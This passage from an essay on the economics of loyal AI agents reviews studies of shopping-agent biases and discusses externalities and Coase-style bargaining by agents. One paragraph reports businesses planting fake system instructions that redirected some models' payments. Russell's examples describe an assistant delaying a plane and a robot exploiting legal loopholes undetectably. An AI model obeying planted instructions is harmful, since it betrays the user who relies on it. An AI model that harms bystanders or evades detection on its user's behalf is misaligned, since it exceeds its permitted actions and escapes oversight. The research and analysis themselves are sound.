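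Some of this exploitation could arise without anybody intending it. Online sellers routinely show two versions of a message to different customers and keep the version that sells more. *TourMart* (2026), which is about AI travel agents, points out that these tests can't distinguish a message that leads a traveller to a better hotel from one that steers them to a worse hotel with a higher commission. If a seller tests thousands of AI-written messages this way, the result may look like a deliberate scheme to exploit mistakes, but it would be an example of Nozick's filtering process.

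### How well buyers' agents shop

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which AI assistants shopped on behalf of customers and other AI agents represented contractors or Mexican restaurants. In the larger version, 100 customers faced 300 businesses. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as parking, and a purchase was worth nothing unless it met every requirement. Assistants had to talk to the businesses to learn their prices and extras. The study measured consumer welfare as the value of the needs that the assistants met, minus the prices they paid. It tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and three smaller open models.

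When the market gave each assistant the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible welfare. The proprietary models did worse when they had to search for themselves, but they still beat a shopper who picks the cheapest business with the right menu and ignores the extras. This is encouraging because a busy person might shop much like that.

Welfare fell as the number of search results rose from 3 to 100. It fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 65.4% with Sonnet 4, and by 44% with GPT-5, though the experimenters had set GPT-5 to reason as little as possible. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could see, so they got little of the benefit that easier searching is supposed to bring.

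The assistants also accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. Bansal and colleagues report that responding first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, but the ratio was 4.5 in at least one case, where GPT-4.1 accepted 60% of first proposals from contractors and 13.3% of third proposals. Accepting the first good offer does no harm if later offers are no better. But if sellers learn that agents behave this way, they will gain more by answering quickly than by cutting prices, and the welfare theorem relies on price competition.

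In another experiment, some businesses tried to deceive the agents. They made up awards and happy customers, warned of food poisoning at other restaurants, or planted text that looked like instructions from the system. Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of this, but GPT-4o and two of the open models did not. Planted instructions often redirected all of those models' payments to the dishonest business.

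*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested how Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose from a mock shopping page with eight products. When one product was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. All three models favoured the top row. Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. An "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to 19.9% with GPT-4.1, 24.3% with Sonnet 4 and 42.6% with Gemini. A "Sponsored" label lowered it to around 8% or 9%. The agents marked down advertised products but favoured those the shop itself recommended, which gives the shop a great deal of power over what they buy.

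Human shoppers have similar weaknesses. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports that changing the order of products shifted people's choices by 4 percentage points and persuasive nudges shifted them by 9.9. Agents' responses to order, ratings, prices and nudges went as high as 90 points or more. Ben presumably wants his agent to respond strongly to price, but not to nudges.

Newer models have replaced most of those in the 2025 experiments, and no direct replication of the first-offer result seems to have appeared. The closest later test, *PriceBench* (Kireyev 2026), examined the effect of listing order by giving 28 models, including GPT-5.4, the same 3,600 choices between New York hotels. Five small models picked the first hotel at least 88% of the time, whatever it offered. The other 23 did not simply follow the order of the list, and 21 of them clearly favoured lower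 prices, so more capable models may no longer show the crudest form of this bias.

They differed in what they bought, though. GPT-5.4's bookings averaged $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini's averaged $393 on identical tasks. The smallest version of GPT-5.4 valued an extra point of review score almost five times as highly as the largest did. Neither preference is a mistake in itself, but the guest pays for a booking based on the model's preferences.

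Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured sellers' influence on a model as a price premium. They added a selling point to one of two matched products and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. Six selling points each won at least 95% of choices when the prices were equal, but their value ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price. Some, such as a large number of previous customers, may be worth paying for if they are true. But one of the largest premiums went to a product described as kept by nine out of ten buyers over one described as returned by one in ten, which means the same thing. An agent that pays extra for wording is making the kind of mistake it should prevent, and it may make that mistake for everyone who uses the same model.

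### Agents with divided loyalties

The agents in these tests at least had instructions to work for the buyer. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors. Bowling-shoe agents are convenient and work well with the platform's systems, but they may steer users towards whatever the platform wants to sell.

*Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), uses Amazon as its example. In May 2026, Amazon combined several features into a shopping agent called Alexa for Shopping, which draws on a customer's purchase history and can buy from other companies' websites. Customers don't learn how the agent weighs Amazon's products against alternatives, or whether advertising relationships affect its advice. Genasci Smith and colleagues object that Amazon has a reason to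 make the agent cheat customers and that customers couldn't tell if it did, though they don't show that it cheats anyone.

An agent could favour a seller through the questions it asks, without making a false statement or even a recommendation. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) uses a synthetic test to examine this possibility. Ben might end up with a more expensive hotel if his agent asks about pools but never about his budget.

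Even the technical definition of success can leave users out. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), which studies ways to place advertisements in chatbots' answers, defines social welfare as the sum of what advertisers and the platform gain. Although the paper calls for the advertisements to be truthful and clearly marked, a system could maximise that sum while making users worse off, and no impartial standard would count that as a success.

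Users have one easy defence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that adding a thirty-token request, perhaps twenty words, to the user's message removed the effect of sponsorship on recommendations in all twelve models it tested, except when the sponsored products were harmful. The defence only helps users who know about it, so careless customers remain unprotected.

Genasci Smith and colleagues propose a legal duty of loyalty for companies that develop and deploy agents, starting in fields such as health care and finance. Companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence an agent, and could not steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests. They would need consent to use data for anything beyond the user's instructions, and separate consent before certain high-stakes actions. Genasci Smith and colleagues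 argue that disclosure alone is too weak, and they doubt that lawsuits would be enough, because customers can't see the steering and each loses only a little. The small effect of Salvi and colleagues' warning labels supports the point about disclosure. A regulator would face a version of the problem in *TourMart*, since it would need to know which hotel was best for the traveller as well as which one the traveller booked.

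In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) propose changing who controls the agent. Their "agent advocates" would run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud, and would have no obligations to a platform. They expect platform agents to be the default, because the big platforms already have the users, the data and the money. They also think an agent that knows someone as well as a close friend does could manipulate that person far more effectively than targeted advertising does, and that users would find it hard to leave. To prevent this, they call for public access to computing power and independent models, open technical standards, and rules that stop platforms from shutting out competitors.

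The case for user-controlled agents seems right about conflicts of interest. But Shahidi and colleagues warn that platforms might slow down or block agents they don't own. Control over an agent can also make it loyal without making it good at shopping. If Ana's private agent runs on a model that favours the top row of a page, it will favour the top row when it shops for her.

### How sellers might respond

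When sellers can no longer profit from one kind of mistake, they have a reason to look for another. This happened on a price-comparison website, an earlier kind of shopping tool, where Glenn and Sara Ellison (2009), whom Shahidi and colleagues cite, studied sellers of computer parts. The site made customers extremely sensitive to the listed price, so sellers listed a cheap, inferior product to attract them and then tried to sell them a better one. Shahidi and colleagues expect firms to respond to capable agents with more sophisticated ways of obscuring prices.

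Agents do have an advantage that the comparison website lacked. Obscuring information often works only because people find reading tedious, and software can read a forty-page contract as easily as a price tag. Sellers may therefore exploit the agent's weaknesses instead of the customer's. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI rewrite a product's description, without inventing features, to appeal to the shopping agents. The new description made no significant difference in three quarters of cases, but in the others it had large effects, including a gain of 23.6 percentage points in market share for one phone case.

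An agent would find it harder to deal with a price that the seller never posts. If hotels replace their price lists with individual offers, what a guest pays may depend on how well the agents haggle. The hotel in the earlier example could drop its parking fee and quote Ben a room price based on what it has learned about him. His agent would find no hidden charge, but Ben might still pay 120 pounds.

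## Which harms to others count: price effects and direct effects

When Ben's agent finds him a cheaper hotel, a more expensive hotel loses a customer. Its owner is worse off, but this alone doesn't show that the market has failed. Almost every purchase harms somebody, such as a rival seller who loses the sale or another buyer who then faces a slightly higher price. If all such harms counted against loyal agents, the invisible-hand argument would fail even in markets that meet every condition of the first welfare theorem. Economists therefore distinguish effects that work only through prices from effects that reach people directly.

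### Two kinds of externality

A price effect is a pecuniary externality, and a direct effect is a technological externality. The first welfare theorem assumes that there are no technological externalities. *A Tale of Two Externalities* gives an example of each kind. When a Burger King opens in a town, McDonald's makes less profit but can still produce as much as before. When pollution falls on a winery's grapes, the winemaker gets less wine from the same inputs.

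Berta (2017), in *On the definition of externality as a missing market*, traces the distinction to the economist Jacob Viner in 1931. Economists were then arguing about industries whose growth raised costs for existing firms. Lagueux, in *Learning from the debate on externalities*, describes how they came to see that these higher costs were no loss to society, and quotes the economists Ellis and Fellner's remark that "rent is not a cost in social resources." If a hundred new cafés bid up the rent of high-street shops, the old cafés pay more, but the landlords receive the extra money and the higher rent uses up no additional resources.

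In 1954, Tibor Scitovsky wrote that externalities in the theory of competitive markets are technological, meaning direct interactions among producers and consumers outside the market mechanism. He used a wider meaning for the theory of industrialisation in poor countries, where price effects also count because an investment's profit may be a poor guide to its value.

Berta notes that some later economists wanted to limit the word "externality" to unintended side effects. Kenneth Arrow's definition, an effect for which no market exists, also covers intended effects. The broader definition is more useful here, because a loyal agent might harm somebody deliberately, and that person loses just as much as if the harm were unintended.

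### Why price effects cancel out

Suppose Ana runs a café and pays a firm 60 pounds a month to service her coffee machine. The work costs the firm 45 pounds. Her agent finds another firm that charges 50 and has costs of 40. When she switches, the first firm loses 15 pounds of profit, while Ana saves 10 and the second firm earns 10. The gains exceed the loss by 5 pounds because the second firm does the work for 5 pounds less. If the first firm had kept her by cutting its price to 50, it would have lost 10 pounds and she would have gained 10, with no change in the total.

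*Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* (Greenwald and Stiglitz, 1986) explains in general terms why the gains and losses from a small price change cancel out. Suppose milk goes up by a penny in a town that buys 1,000 bottles a day. Buyers lose 10 pounds a day and sellers gain 10. If buyers purchase *x* bottles and sellers supply *y*, a small price rise *dp* changes their combined gain by (*y* − *x*)*dp*, which is zero because supply equals demand. Some people will buy less milk, but anyone who gives up a bottle to avoid paying an extra penny valued it at no more than a penny above the old price. The loss from such adjustments is negligible when the price change is small, a result economists derive from the envelope theorem.

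This reasoning holds only if people and firms take prices as given and do the best they can at those prices, supply equals demand, and all profits go to people inside the economy. A town council that counted only its own residents would see a loss whenever rents rose and the landlords lived abroad, while an impartial standard would count the landlords too.

Greenwald and Stiglitz then ask whether a small tax could improve on a market without taxes. The government compensates every household so that it is exactly as well off as before, and they calculate how much revenue is left over. For a small tax *t*, the answer is

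d*R*/d*t* = Π − *B*

where Π is the change in firms' profits and *B* is the change in what households must spend to stay equally well off. Both terms count only direct effects, such as a change in pollution. The price changes have dropped out, so if there are no direct effects, the tax gains nothing.

### Russell's delayed plane

*AI loyalty* retells an example of a direct effect from the AI researcher Stuart Russell. A man has accidentally arranged two dinners for the same evening, one with his wife for their twentieth anniversary and one with the secretary-general, who is flying in for it. His AI assistant solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane.

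Suppose the plane is carrying 150 other passengers, who each lose two hours and value their time at 15 pounds an hour. Together they lose time worth 4,500 pounds, and nobody else gains it. The anniversary dinner is probably worth less than that, but the assistant had no need to compare the two because it didn't have to pay for the delay.

A loyal agent obeys the law, which would presumably stop it from tampering with a flight, but Russell doesn't think this solves the problem. In passages quoted in Overcoming Bias' review *Russell's Human Compatible*, he imagines a robot called Robbie whose owner, Harriet, cares nothing for other people. Making Harriet strictly liable for the harm would only ensure that Robbie acted undetectably. Even if someone prevented the outright crimes, Robbie would push into queues and find innumerable other ways to benefit Harriet that are "strictly legal but become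 intolerable when carried out on a large scale". Russell thinks people mostly leave such loopholes alone because they understand the moral principles behind the rules or aren't ingenious enough to find them, but a capable agent would find the loopholes easily.

The queue is a less obvious case than the plane. If each customer takes two minutes to serve and Robbie pushes in front of ten people, Harriet saves twenty minutes and the others lose two minutes each, or twenty in total. So a direct effect isn't always a net loss. But if Harriet had to buy her place from the others, she would only do it when her time was worth more than theirs. Robbie pushes in whenever she would like to get home sooner, even if their time is worth more.

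According to *AI loyalty*, Russell's solution is for the assistant to follow consequentialism, which judges actions by their results for everyone. The paper replies that true loyalty already means reflecting the user's values, etiquette and general preferences. Simple assistants would have this consideration for others built in, and users would accept it by choosing the product. More advanced ones could let users set how much weight to give other people, above a required minimum. The most sophisticated could learn the weights from the user's decisions, within hard ethical limits, and could ask the user to reconsider requests that seemed wrong.

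This is a good reply for considerate users. If Ana would be horrified to learn that her agent had delayed a plane for her, an agent that leaves the plane alone is still fully loyal. But for Harriet, only the required minimum and the hard limits make a difference, and they make her agent give other people weight she never asked it to give. The reply protects strangers from Harriet by making her agent less loyal, which seems to concede Russell's point.

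*AI loyalty* acknowledges that learning from users would do nothing about amoral users. It expects new laws and social norms to deal with them, often after newsworthy transgressions. This may be too hopeful if agents learn to act undetectably, because a plane they delayed, for example, would look like any other late plane and go unreported.

### Sorting the complaints

The same question, whether anyone receives what the other person loses, can sort many complaints about agents.

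| Complaint | What others lose | Who receives it | Kind of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's agent outbids Ben for a flat | The chance to rent it at the old price | The landlord, as higher rent | Price |
| Ana's agent finds a cheaper supplier | The old supplier's profit | Ana and the new supplier | Price |
| Ana's agent floods inboxes with messages | Recipients' time | Nobody | Direct |
| Ana's agent books six restaurant tables and cancels five at the last minute | Other diners' evenings and the restaurant's takings | Nobody | Direct |

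Real cases often combine price effects and direct effects. Outbidding Ben is a price effect, but Ana's agent might also apply for thirty flats at once to keep her options open. Thirty landlords then check her references, and twenty-nine waste their time. A plumber who lowers his price to win Ana's business only transfers money to her, but if her agent asks eight plumbers to drive over and give free estimates, the seven who don't get the job each lose an afternoon. Only the direct effects reduce total welfare in these cases, so a critic should object to the applications and the estimates.

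If the restaurant charged a deposit that covered the expected cost of an empty table, Ana's agent would hold spare tables only when they were worth that much to her. Lagueux argues that "externality" is a residual concept, a name for whatever economists' idea of a market leaves out. A harm can therefore move from one class to the other when somebody starts charging for it, even if the agent's behavior stays the same.

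The job that Ana and Ben both want is harder to classify. If Ana wins it by accepting a lower salary, Ben loses through a price change and the employer gains. If she wins because her agent polished her CV, no price has changed, and the work on the CV may have been wasted. Economists have long worried about cases like this. According to Lagueux, Arthur Pigou's 1920 list of uncompensated harms and benefits included purely competitive advertising, alongside factory smoke and lighthouses.

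### Hidden information and missing markets

Price effects cancel out only if the two assumptions above hold and prices reflect real costs. Greenwald and Stiglitz show that these effects generally do not cancel out when people have imperfect information or markets are incomplete.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 households fully against fire, can't see what precautions they take, and charges just enough to pay the expected claims. A fire extinguisher costs 30 pounds and would reduce a household's expected damage by 100 pounds. Ben's agent correctly points out that the insurer would pay for the damage, and advises him not to buy one. Ben saves 30 pounds, and everybody's premium goes up by a penny. If every agent gives the same advice, each household saves 30 pounds but pays 100 pounds more for insurance. The neighbours are harmed only through the price of insurance, but nobody else gains what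 they lose, because the extra premiums pay for repairing fire damage. Greenwald and Stiglitz recommend subsidising products that reduce insured losses, such as fire extinguishers, and taxing products that increase them, such as alcohol.

Hidden quality works similarly. If buyers know only the average quality of the goods on sale, each seller who enters or leaves the market changes that average for everyone. Greenwald and Stiglitz find that any small tax or subsidy that raises average quality is beneficial, even after counting what it costs the owners of better goods to sell them.

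Missing insurance markets can also turn a price effect into a real loss. Suppose Ben grows potatoes and can't insure his harvest. In a good year he sells 120 sacks at 8 pounds, and in a bad year 80 sacks at 12 pounds, so he earns 960 pounds either way. Shoppers' agents then start buying from distant farms whenever local potatoes are expensive, and the price settles at 9.60 pounds every year. Ben now earns 1,152 pounds in good years and 768 in bad ones. If good and bad years are equally common, his average income hasn't changed, but it now rises or falls by a fifth because price changes no longer offset changes in his harvest. His customers gain from cheaper potatoes in bad years, and their gain may well be larger than his loss, but adding up the money would miss the risk he now bears. *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete* (Lee and Zeckhauser, 1982)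 had already linked price effects to the absence of insurance and other contracts that pay out if a particular event occurs.

These exceptions could be so common that the rule rarely applies. Greenwald and Stiglitz think that "for practical purposes, all economies" have imperfect information and incomplete markets. In *The Invisible Hand and Modern Welfare Economics* (1991), Stiglitz suggests that the invisible hand may be invisible because, like the emperor's new clothes, it isn't there. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier accepts that externalities are the norm but hopes that AI agents can bargain over them.

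Greenwald and Stiglitz prove that some tax or subsidy could almost always make everyone better off, but not that any particular price effect is harmful. For example, agents that talk people out of buying fire extinguishers make an insurance market worse, while agents that could verify precautions for the insurer would make it better. Greenwald and Stiglitz also leave aside the politics of passing the right taxes, and they note that a government needs a good deal of information to compensate the losers. So anyone who objects to a price effect still has to explain how the hidden information or missing market turns one person's loss into an overall loss.

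### Market power

A firm with market power can charge more than its product costs to make, so some people go without it even though they value it above its cost. Suppose the only seller of a printer cartridge charges 30 pounds for something that costs 10 to produce. Ben would pay 20, so he doesn't buy one. If agents negotiate the price down to 15, the seller earns 15 pounds less on each existing sale and the customer saves the same amount. Ben now buys a cartridge too, which leaves him 5 pounds better off and gives the seller another 5 pounds of profit, for an overall gain of 10 pounds.

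If every agent sends its user to the cheapest supplier until the others close, the survivor may be able to raise its price. Customers who then stop buying are worse off, and the supplier doesn't gain what they lose. Taxes on goods cause a similar loss because they also raise the price buyers pay above what the product costs to make.

### Who gains and who loses

A price change may alter total well-being even when one person's loss in money exactly equals another's gain. Suppose a person's well-being is the natural logarithm of their monthly income, so that a 5% change matters equally to rich and poor. Ben has 1,000 pounds a month and his landlord has 10,000. Agents bid up rents in Ben's area, and he pays his landlord an extra 50 pounds a month.

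- Ben loses ln(1,000) − ln(950), or about 0.051.
- His landlord gains ln(10,050) − ln(10,000), or about 0.005.

Ben's loss of well-being is about ten times the landlord's gain. For total well-being to stay the same, the landlord would have to gain about 526 pounds when Ben loses 50. The ratio depends on the formula. With the square roots used earlier to compare ways of dividing 100 pounds, Ben's loss would be about three times the landlord's gain. But under any formula in which money matters less to richer people, Ben loses more well-being than the landlord gains.

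This can also count in favour of agents. If Ben's shopping agent saves him 50 pounds at the expense of a shareholder with 10,000 a month, Ben gains about 0.049 and the shareholder loses about 0.005. This could be an improvement by an impartial standard even if the agent did not increase efficiency.

Greenwald and Stiglitz set distribution aside by assuming that the government offsets any changes in it with lump-sum payments. They note that if it can't, the calculation must weight different people's gains and losses. Stiglitz argues that governments know too little to separate fairness from efficiency as neatly as the second welfare theorem suggests. A defender of loyal agents therefore can't dismiss Ben's higher rent as a mere transfer unless someone actually compensates him.

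### A test for any complaint

When somebody complains that an agent has made them worse off, four steps help to decide whether the complaint counts by an impartial standard.

1. Work out what they lost and whether anybody received it. Lost profits and higher rents usually become somebody else's income. Lost time and sleep usually don't.
2. If nobody received it, compare the loss with what the agent's principal gained. Where many agents are likely to do the same thing, compare the totals.
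3. If somebody did receive it, look for hidden information, missing insurance or market power, which could make the total loss larger than the total gain.
4. If the sums still match, ask whether the loser is poorer than the winner and whether anyone will compensate them.

Suppose Ben complains that agents have pushed up the price of second-hand bicycles by spotting every bargain within minutes. The sellers receive the extra money. There are many of them, and a buyer can test-ride a bicycle before paying, so there is probably nothing to find at the third step. Ben's complaint then depends on whether sellers are richer than buyers. They may be, slightly, but taxing rich people would probably help him more than slowing down the agents.

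## Whether agents can bargain harmful side effects away

People can agree on a price for a harm even when the market doesn't set one. If Ana's café keeps its neighbours awake, they could pay her to be quiet, or she could pay them to put up with the noise. Such deals are rare, partly because finding everyone affected and haggling with them takes so long. Loyal agents could do both in seconds. The most ambitious form of the invisible-hand argument is that agents will make bargaining so quick and easy that those who cause harm and those who suffer it will reach efficient deals by themselves.

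### The Coase theorem

The idea comes from the economist Ronald Coase. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), he imagines a cattle-raiser whose third steer would trample 3 dollars' worth of a neighbouring farmer's crops. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, the steer costs him 3 dollars in compensation. If it doesn't, the farmer will offer him up to 3 dollars not to keep the steer, which he forgoes by keeping it. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it is worth more than 3 dollars to him.

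Economists now call this result the Coase theorem, though they disagree about what it states. In *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, Medema (2020) gives a two-part version. If people are rational and bargaining costs nothing, they will reach an efficient result whoever starts with the legal rights. That result will also be the same in every case, as long as people's wealth doesn't affect how much they value what is at stake and they can afford to pay what it is worth to them. Medema counts the cost of information as a cost of bargaining, so the theorem requires everyone to know everything relevant about everyone else.

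Suppose a concert in the café garden is worth 60 pounds to Ana, but ten neighbours would each lose sleep they value at 10 pounds. Their total loss of 100 pounds exceeds her gain, so the efficient result is no concert.

| Who starts with the right | What happens | Ana's gain | Each neighbour's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The neighbours, to quiet | Ana would have to pay at least 100, so there is no deal and no concert | 0 | 0 |
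| Ana, to make noise | The neighbours pay her 8 each, and she cancels the concert | 80 | −8 |

Any total payment between 60 and 100 pounds would persuade Ana to cancel and cost the neighbours no more than they save. If the concert were worth 150 pounds to her, it would go ahead under either rule. Ana would pay the neighbours between 100 and 150 pounds if they had a right to quiet, and nothing if they didn't. When they can bargain, the law therefore affects who pays but not whether the concert happens.

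### Krier's proposal

Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, thinks AI agents could make these deals routine. Everyone would have an agent as a personal advocate, and it would know their preferences in detail, for example that they tolerate loud music on a Saturday but not on a Sunday. A diesel lorry's agent planning a route would find a "clean air fee" for each street, set higher where a resident's child had asthma. The agent would pay the residents or choose another route. If a neighbour in labour needed to reach the hospital, everyone's agents would drop the price.

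A developer who wanted to build something ugly would have to find a price that every homeowner would accept. The homeowners could form a bargaining club, where each privately enters the lowest payment they would accept and software combines these figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The agents of 10,000 people living near a factory could form a coalition almost instantly and set a joint price for more pollution.

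Krier acknowledges that bargaining has limits. Somebody has to decide who starts with which rights, and he would begin with existing law and leave changes to democratic politics. He accepts that wealth affects the results, since a poor farmer might sell the right to pollute at a low price because he needs cash, and he would settle some community questions by equal votes instead of payments. The state would still enforce contracts, in case the lorry company refused to pay. It would also forbid catastrophic risks, such as the release of a deadly pathogen, which Krier thinks nobody should be able to bargain over.

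The essay is a proposal and reports no trial. Software will probably make it easier to find people, exchange offers and check payments. Efficient deals are much less certain to follow, because economists have found obstacles that remain even when communication is free.

### Haggling when values are private

Suppose Ben is the only neighbour and Ana has the right to make noise. The concert's value to Ana and the value of quiet to Ben could each be anything from 0 to 100 pounds, with every value equally likely. Each knows only their own value. Ben should buy the quiet whenever his value is higher, but his loyal agent will try to pay less than quiet is worth to him, and Ana's will try to get more than the concert is worth to her.

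One simple procedure is for both agents to name a price at the same time and split the difference if Ben's is higher. In the best-known equilibrium of this game, Ana's agent asks for 25 pounds plus two thirds of what the concert is worth to her, and Ben's offers about 8 pounds plus two thirds of what quiet is worth to him. If the concert is worth 45 pounds to Ana and quiet is worth 60 to Ben, her agent asks for 55 and his offers about 48, so there is no deal. The concert goes ahead, although both would have preferred a deal at any price between 45 and 60.

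In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that no bargaining rules can guarantee a deal between a buyer and a seller whenever one would be efficient, unless outside money is added. The proof assumes that the two have independent private values, spread continuously over overlapping ranges, and that either can refuse to take part. Faster agents don't change the result, because the proof covers every possible way of exchanging offers.

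If both values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the buyer's value is higher half the time, by an average of 1/3, so the possible gain averages 1/6. The best rules without a subsidy produce a deal only when the buyer's value is at least 1/4 higher. This happens 9/32 of the time, with an average difference of 1/2, so the average gain falls to 9/64.

| Rules | When a deal happens | Average gain | Share of the possible gain |
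|---|---|---|---|
| Both values are public | The buyer's value is higher | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best rules without a subsidy | The buyer's value is at least 1/4 higher | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | The buyer's value is above 1/2 and the seller's is below | 1/8 | 75% |
| Broker who maximises profit | The buyer's value is at least 1/2 higher | 1/12 | 50% |

*Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade* (Kang and Vondrák, 2019) shows that a fixed price does nearly as well as the best rules. A fixed price also gives neither side a reason to lie. A broker who controls the only channel between buyer and seller does much worse, which is a reason not to let a profit-seeking platform run the negotiations.

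A loss of 16% is not a strong objection to Krier's proposal. Seven out of sixteen worthwhile deals fail under the best rules, but these have the smallest gains, and most negotiations of this kind never start today. Kang and Vondrák find that the losses vanish as the number of buyers and sellers grows. That won't help Ana's ten neighbours, because they can't each buy a separate quiet night.

A subsidy could recover the missing deals. If Ben's figure is 60 and Ana's is 45, he could pay 45, she could receive 60, and an outsider could contribute the other 15. Neither would have reason to lie, because the figure each person gives affects whether there is a deal but not the price that person pays or receives. But the outsider would have to contribute 1/6 on average, which is as much as the deals are worth, and Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no smaller subsidy is enough. Raising the money through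 taxes would probably lose some efficiency elsewhere.

Another solution is for people to commit before they know how much the outcome is worth to them, perhaps by joining a residents' scheme when they move in. Myerson and Satterthwaite credit Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet with rules that are efficient without a subsidy. Under these rules, some people who already know what the outcome is worth to them can expect to lose by taking part, so the scheme would have to stop them from leaving. Agents might instead use personal data to prove to each other what the outcome is worth to their users. This is conjecture, and it would reduce privacy and some loyalty, since Ana's agent would have to reveal the figure it has most reason to hide.

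Private information also makes the initial rights more important. Medema reports a result by McKelvey and Page that the best achievable bargain is biased towards whoever starts with the right, so there will be too much pollution if the polluters have the right and too much abatement if the victims do. Segal and Whinston (2013), in *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining*, also study how the initial rights affect the success of bargaining. A legislature that assigned rights purely for fairness could therefore make later deals less efficient.

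### Hold-outs

Suppose each of the ten neighbours has a right to quiet, and the concert is worth 150 pounds to Ana. If nine of them accept 10 pounds each, the tenth, Ben, can demand up to 60 for his consent. But if two neighbours both demand 60, the total comes to 200 and the concert doesn't happen. Every neighbour's loyal agent has a reason to hold out for more in this way, even when agents can message each other instantly.

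Krier's bargaining club is meant to make honesty each member's best strategy. He argues that because everyone receives the same price, an exaggerated figure might prevent a deal but won't raise anyone's payment. This is true for most members, but if everyone must agree, the most reluctant member's figure sets the price. Suppose nine neighbours would accept 10 pounds and Ben would accept 12. Everyone gets 12 pounds if Ben is honest, but 14 if he claims to need 14, and Ana still agrees to pay because the total is only 140 pounds.

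The club could remove this temptation by having Ana post a price that members can only accept or refuse. Nobody would then gain by lying, but some good deals would fail. If she posted 11 pounds, Ben would refuse and the concert would not happen, even though it is worth 150 pounds and costs the neighbours only 102.

Krier also suggests charging people a percentage of the price they claim. With a 5% fee, Ben would pay 50 pounds to claim that his quiet was worth 1,000. This discourages bluffing, but a nurse who works early shifts and badly needs her sleep would also have to pay for a right she already had. Finally, Krier would make people who block a project compensate everyone who loses out as a result. That would discourage hold-outs, but neighbours who must pay to stop a concert no longer have a right to quiet, and they would again have to raise money together.

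### Free-riding on a joint payment

Suppose Ana has the right to make noise, her concert is again worth 60 pounds, and she will cancel it for 63. If all ten neighbours share the payment, each pays 6.30 and gains 3.70. But if Ben refuses to pay, the other nine can still pay 7 pounds each, and he gets 10 pounds' worth of quiet for free.

Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that a voluntary agreement has two stages. People first decide whether to take part, and only those who do can bargain. In a simple model, they find outcomes ranging from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, and even very small transaction costs can prevent the efficient outcome.

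This can happen with the concert. At least seven neighbours must take part, because six would have to pay 10.50 pounds each for something worth 10. If exactly seven do, each pays 9 and gains 1, and the deal fails if any of them leaves. This outcome is efficient, but it collapses if taking part costs each of them more than a pound on top of the 9. Nobody taking part is also an equilibrium, since no one can pay Ana alone.

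If seven users must pay and three can ride free, every loyal agent will try to make its user one of the three. Suppose the agents can't agree on who pays, and each takes part with the same probability. In equilibrium that probability is about 22%, so seven or more agents take part less than once in 600 attempts.

The agents could promise to pay only if all ten do. If Ben believed the promise, he would know that refusing meant a sleepless night. But if he refused anyway, the other nine would be better off breaking the promise and paying 7 pounds each. Making the promise binding would solve this, but it would also give every neighbour a veto, which they could use to hold out for a smaller share of the bill.

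Another possible repair is to exclude people who don't pay, but this is impossible with quiet and doesn't always work for other goods. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) studies goods that a group can keep for its members, and finds that some people may do better by staying out and negotiating access later. If nine neighbours pay for a soundproof music room, Ben can wait until it is finished and then offer them a few pounds to use it. A later paper by Paltseva and Ellingsen, *Confining the Coase Theorem*, finds that bargaining between two parties is efficient in its model, but that when there are more than two parties and participation is voluntary, some situations have only inefficient outcomes.

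Dixit and Olson outline a form of coercion as a remedy. The neighbours could, for instance, vote on a compulsory levy of 6.30 each. This would stop free-riding, but a deaf neighbour would pay for quiet that doesn't benefit him. The levy would also be much like the taxes that Krier hoped bargaining could often replace.

### Deals that fall apart

Even willing people may be unable to agree on a deal. Medema describes an example in which two firms, A and B, have the right to pollute a third, C. All three can make 40,000 dollars together if they cooperate. If only two cooperate, A and B can make 15,000, A and C 31,000, and B and C 36,000.

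All three firms will stay in the deal only if each pair receives at least what it could make without the third. Those three amounts add up to 82,000 dollars, but this total counts every firm twice, so the firms would need 41,000 dollars between them. They have only 40,000, so however they divide it, two of them can do better by leaving. If negotiating costs agents almost nothing, they could keep making and breaking deals indefinitely.

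This problem may be uncommon. Medema cites a calculation that bargaining succeeds five times out of six if all possible payoffs are equally likely, and notes that the example depends on A and B gaining from a merger. Coase suggested binding contracts with penalties for leaving, which could work well if courts enforce them, but firms may be stuck with a deal after their circumstances change.

### Threats to cause harm

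If people will pay Ana not to hold concerts, she has a reason to plan concerts she doesn't want. Medema quotes the economist Wellisz, who joked in 1964 that Coase's analysis "opens up magnificent business prospects." Suppose the next concert would draw no audience, lose Ana 20 pounds and cost her neighbours 100 pounds' worth of sleep. Her agent could announce it anyway and see what the neighbours offer her to cancel it.

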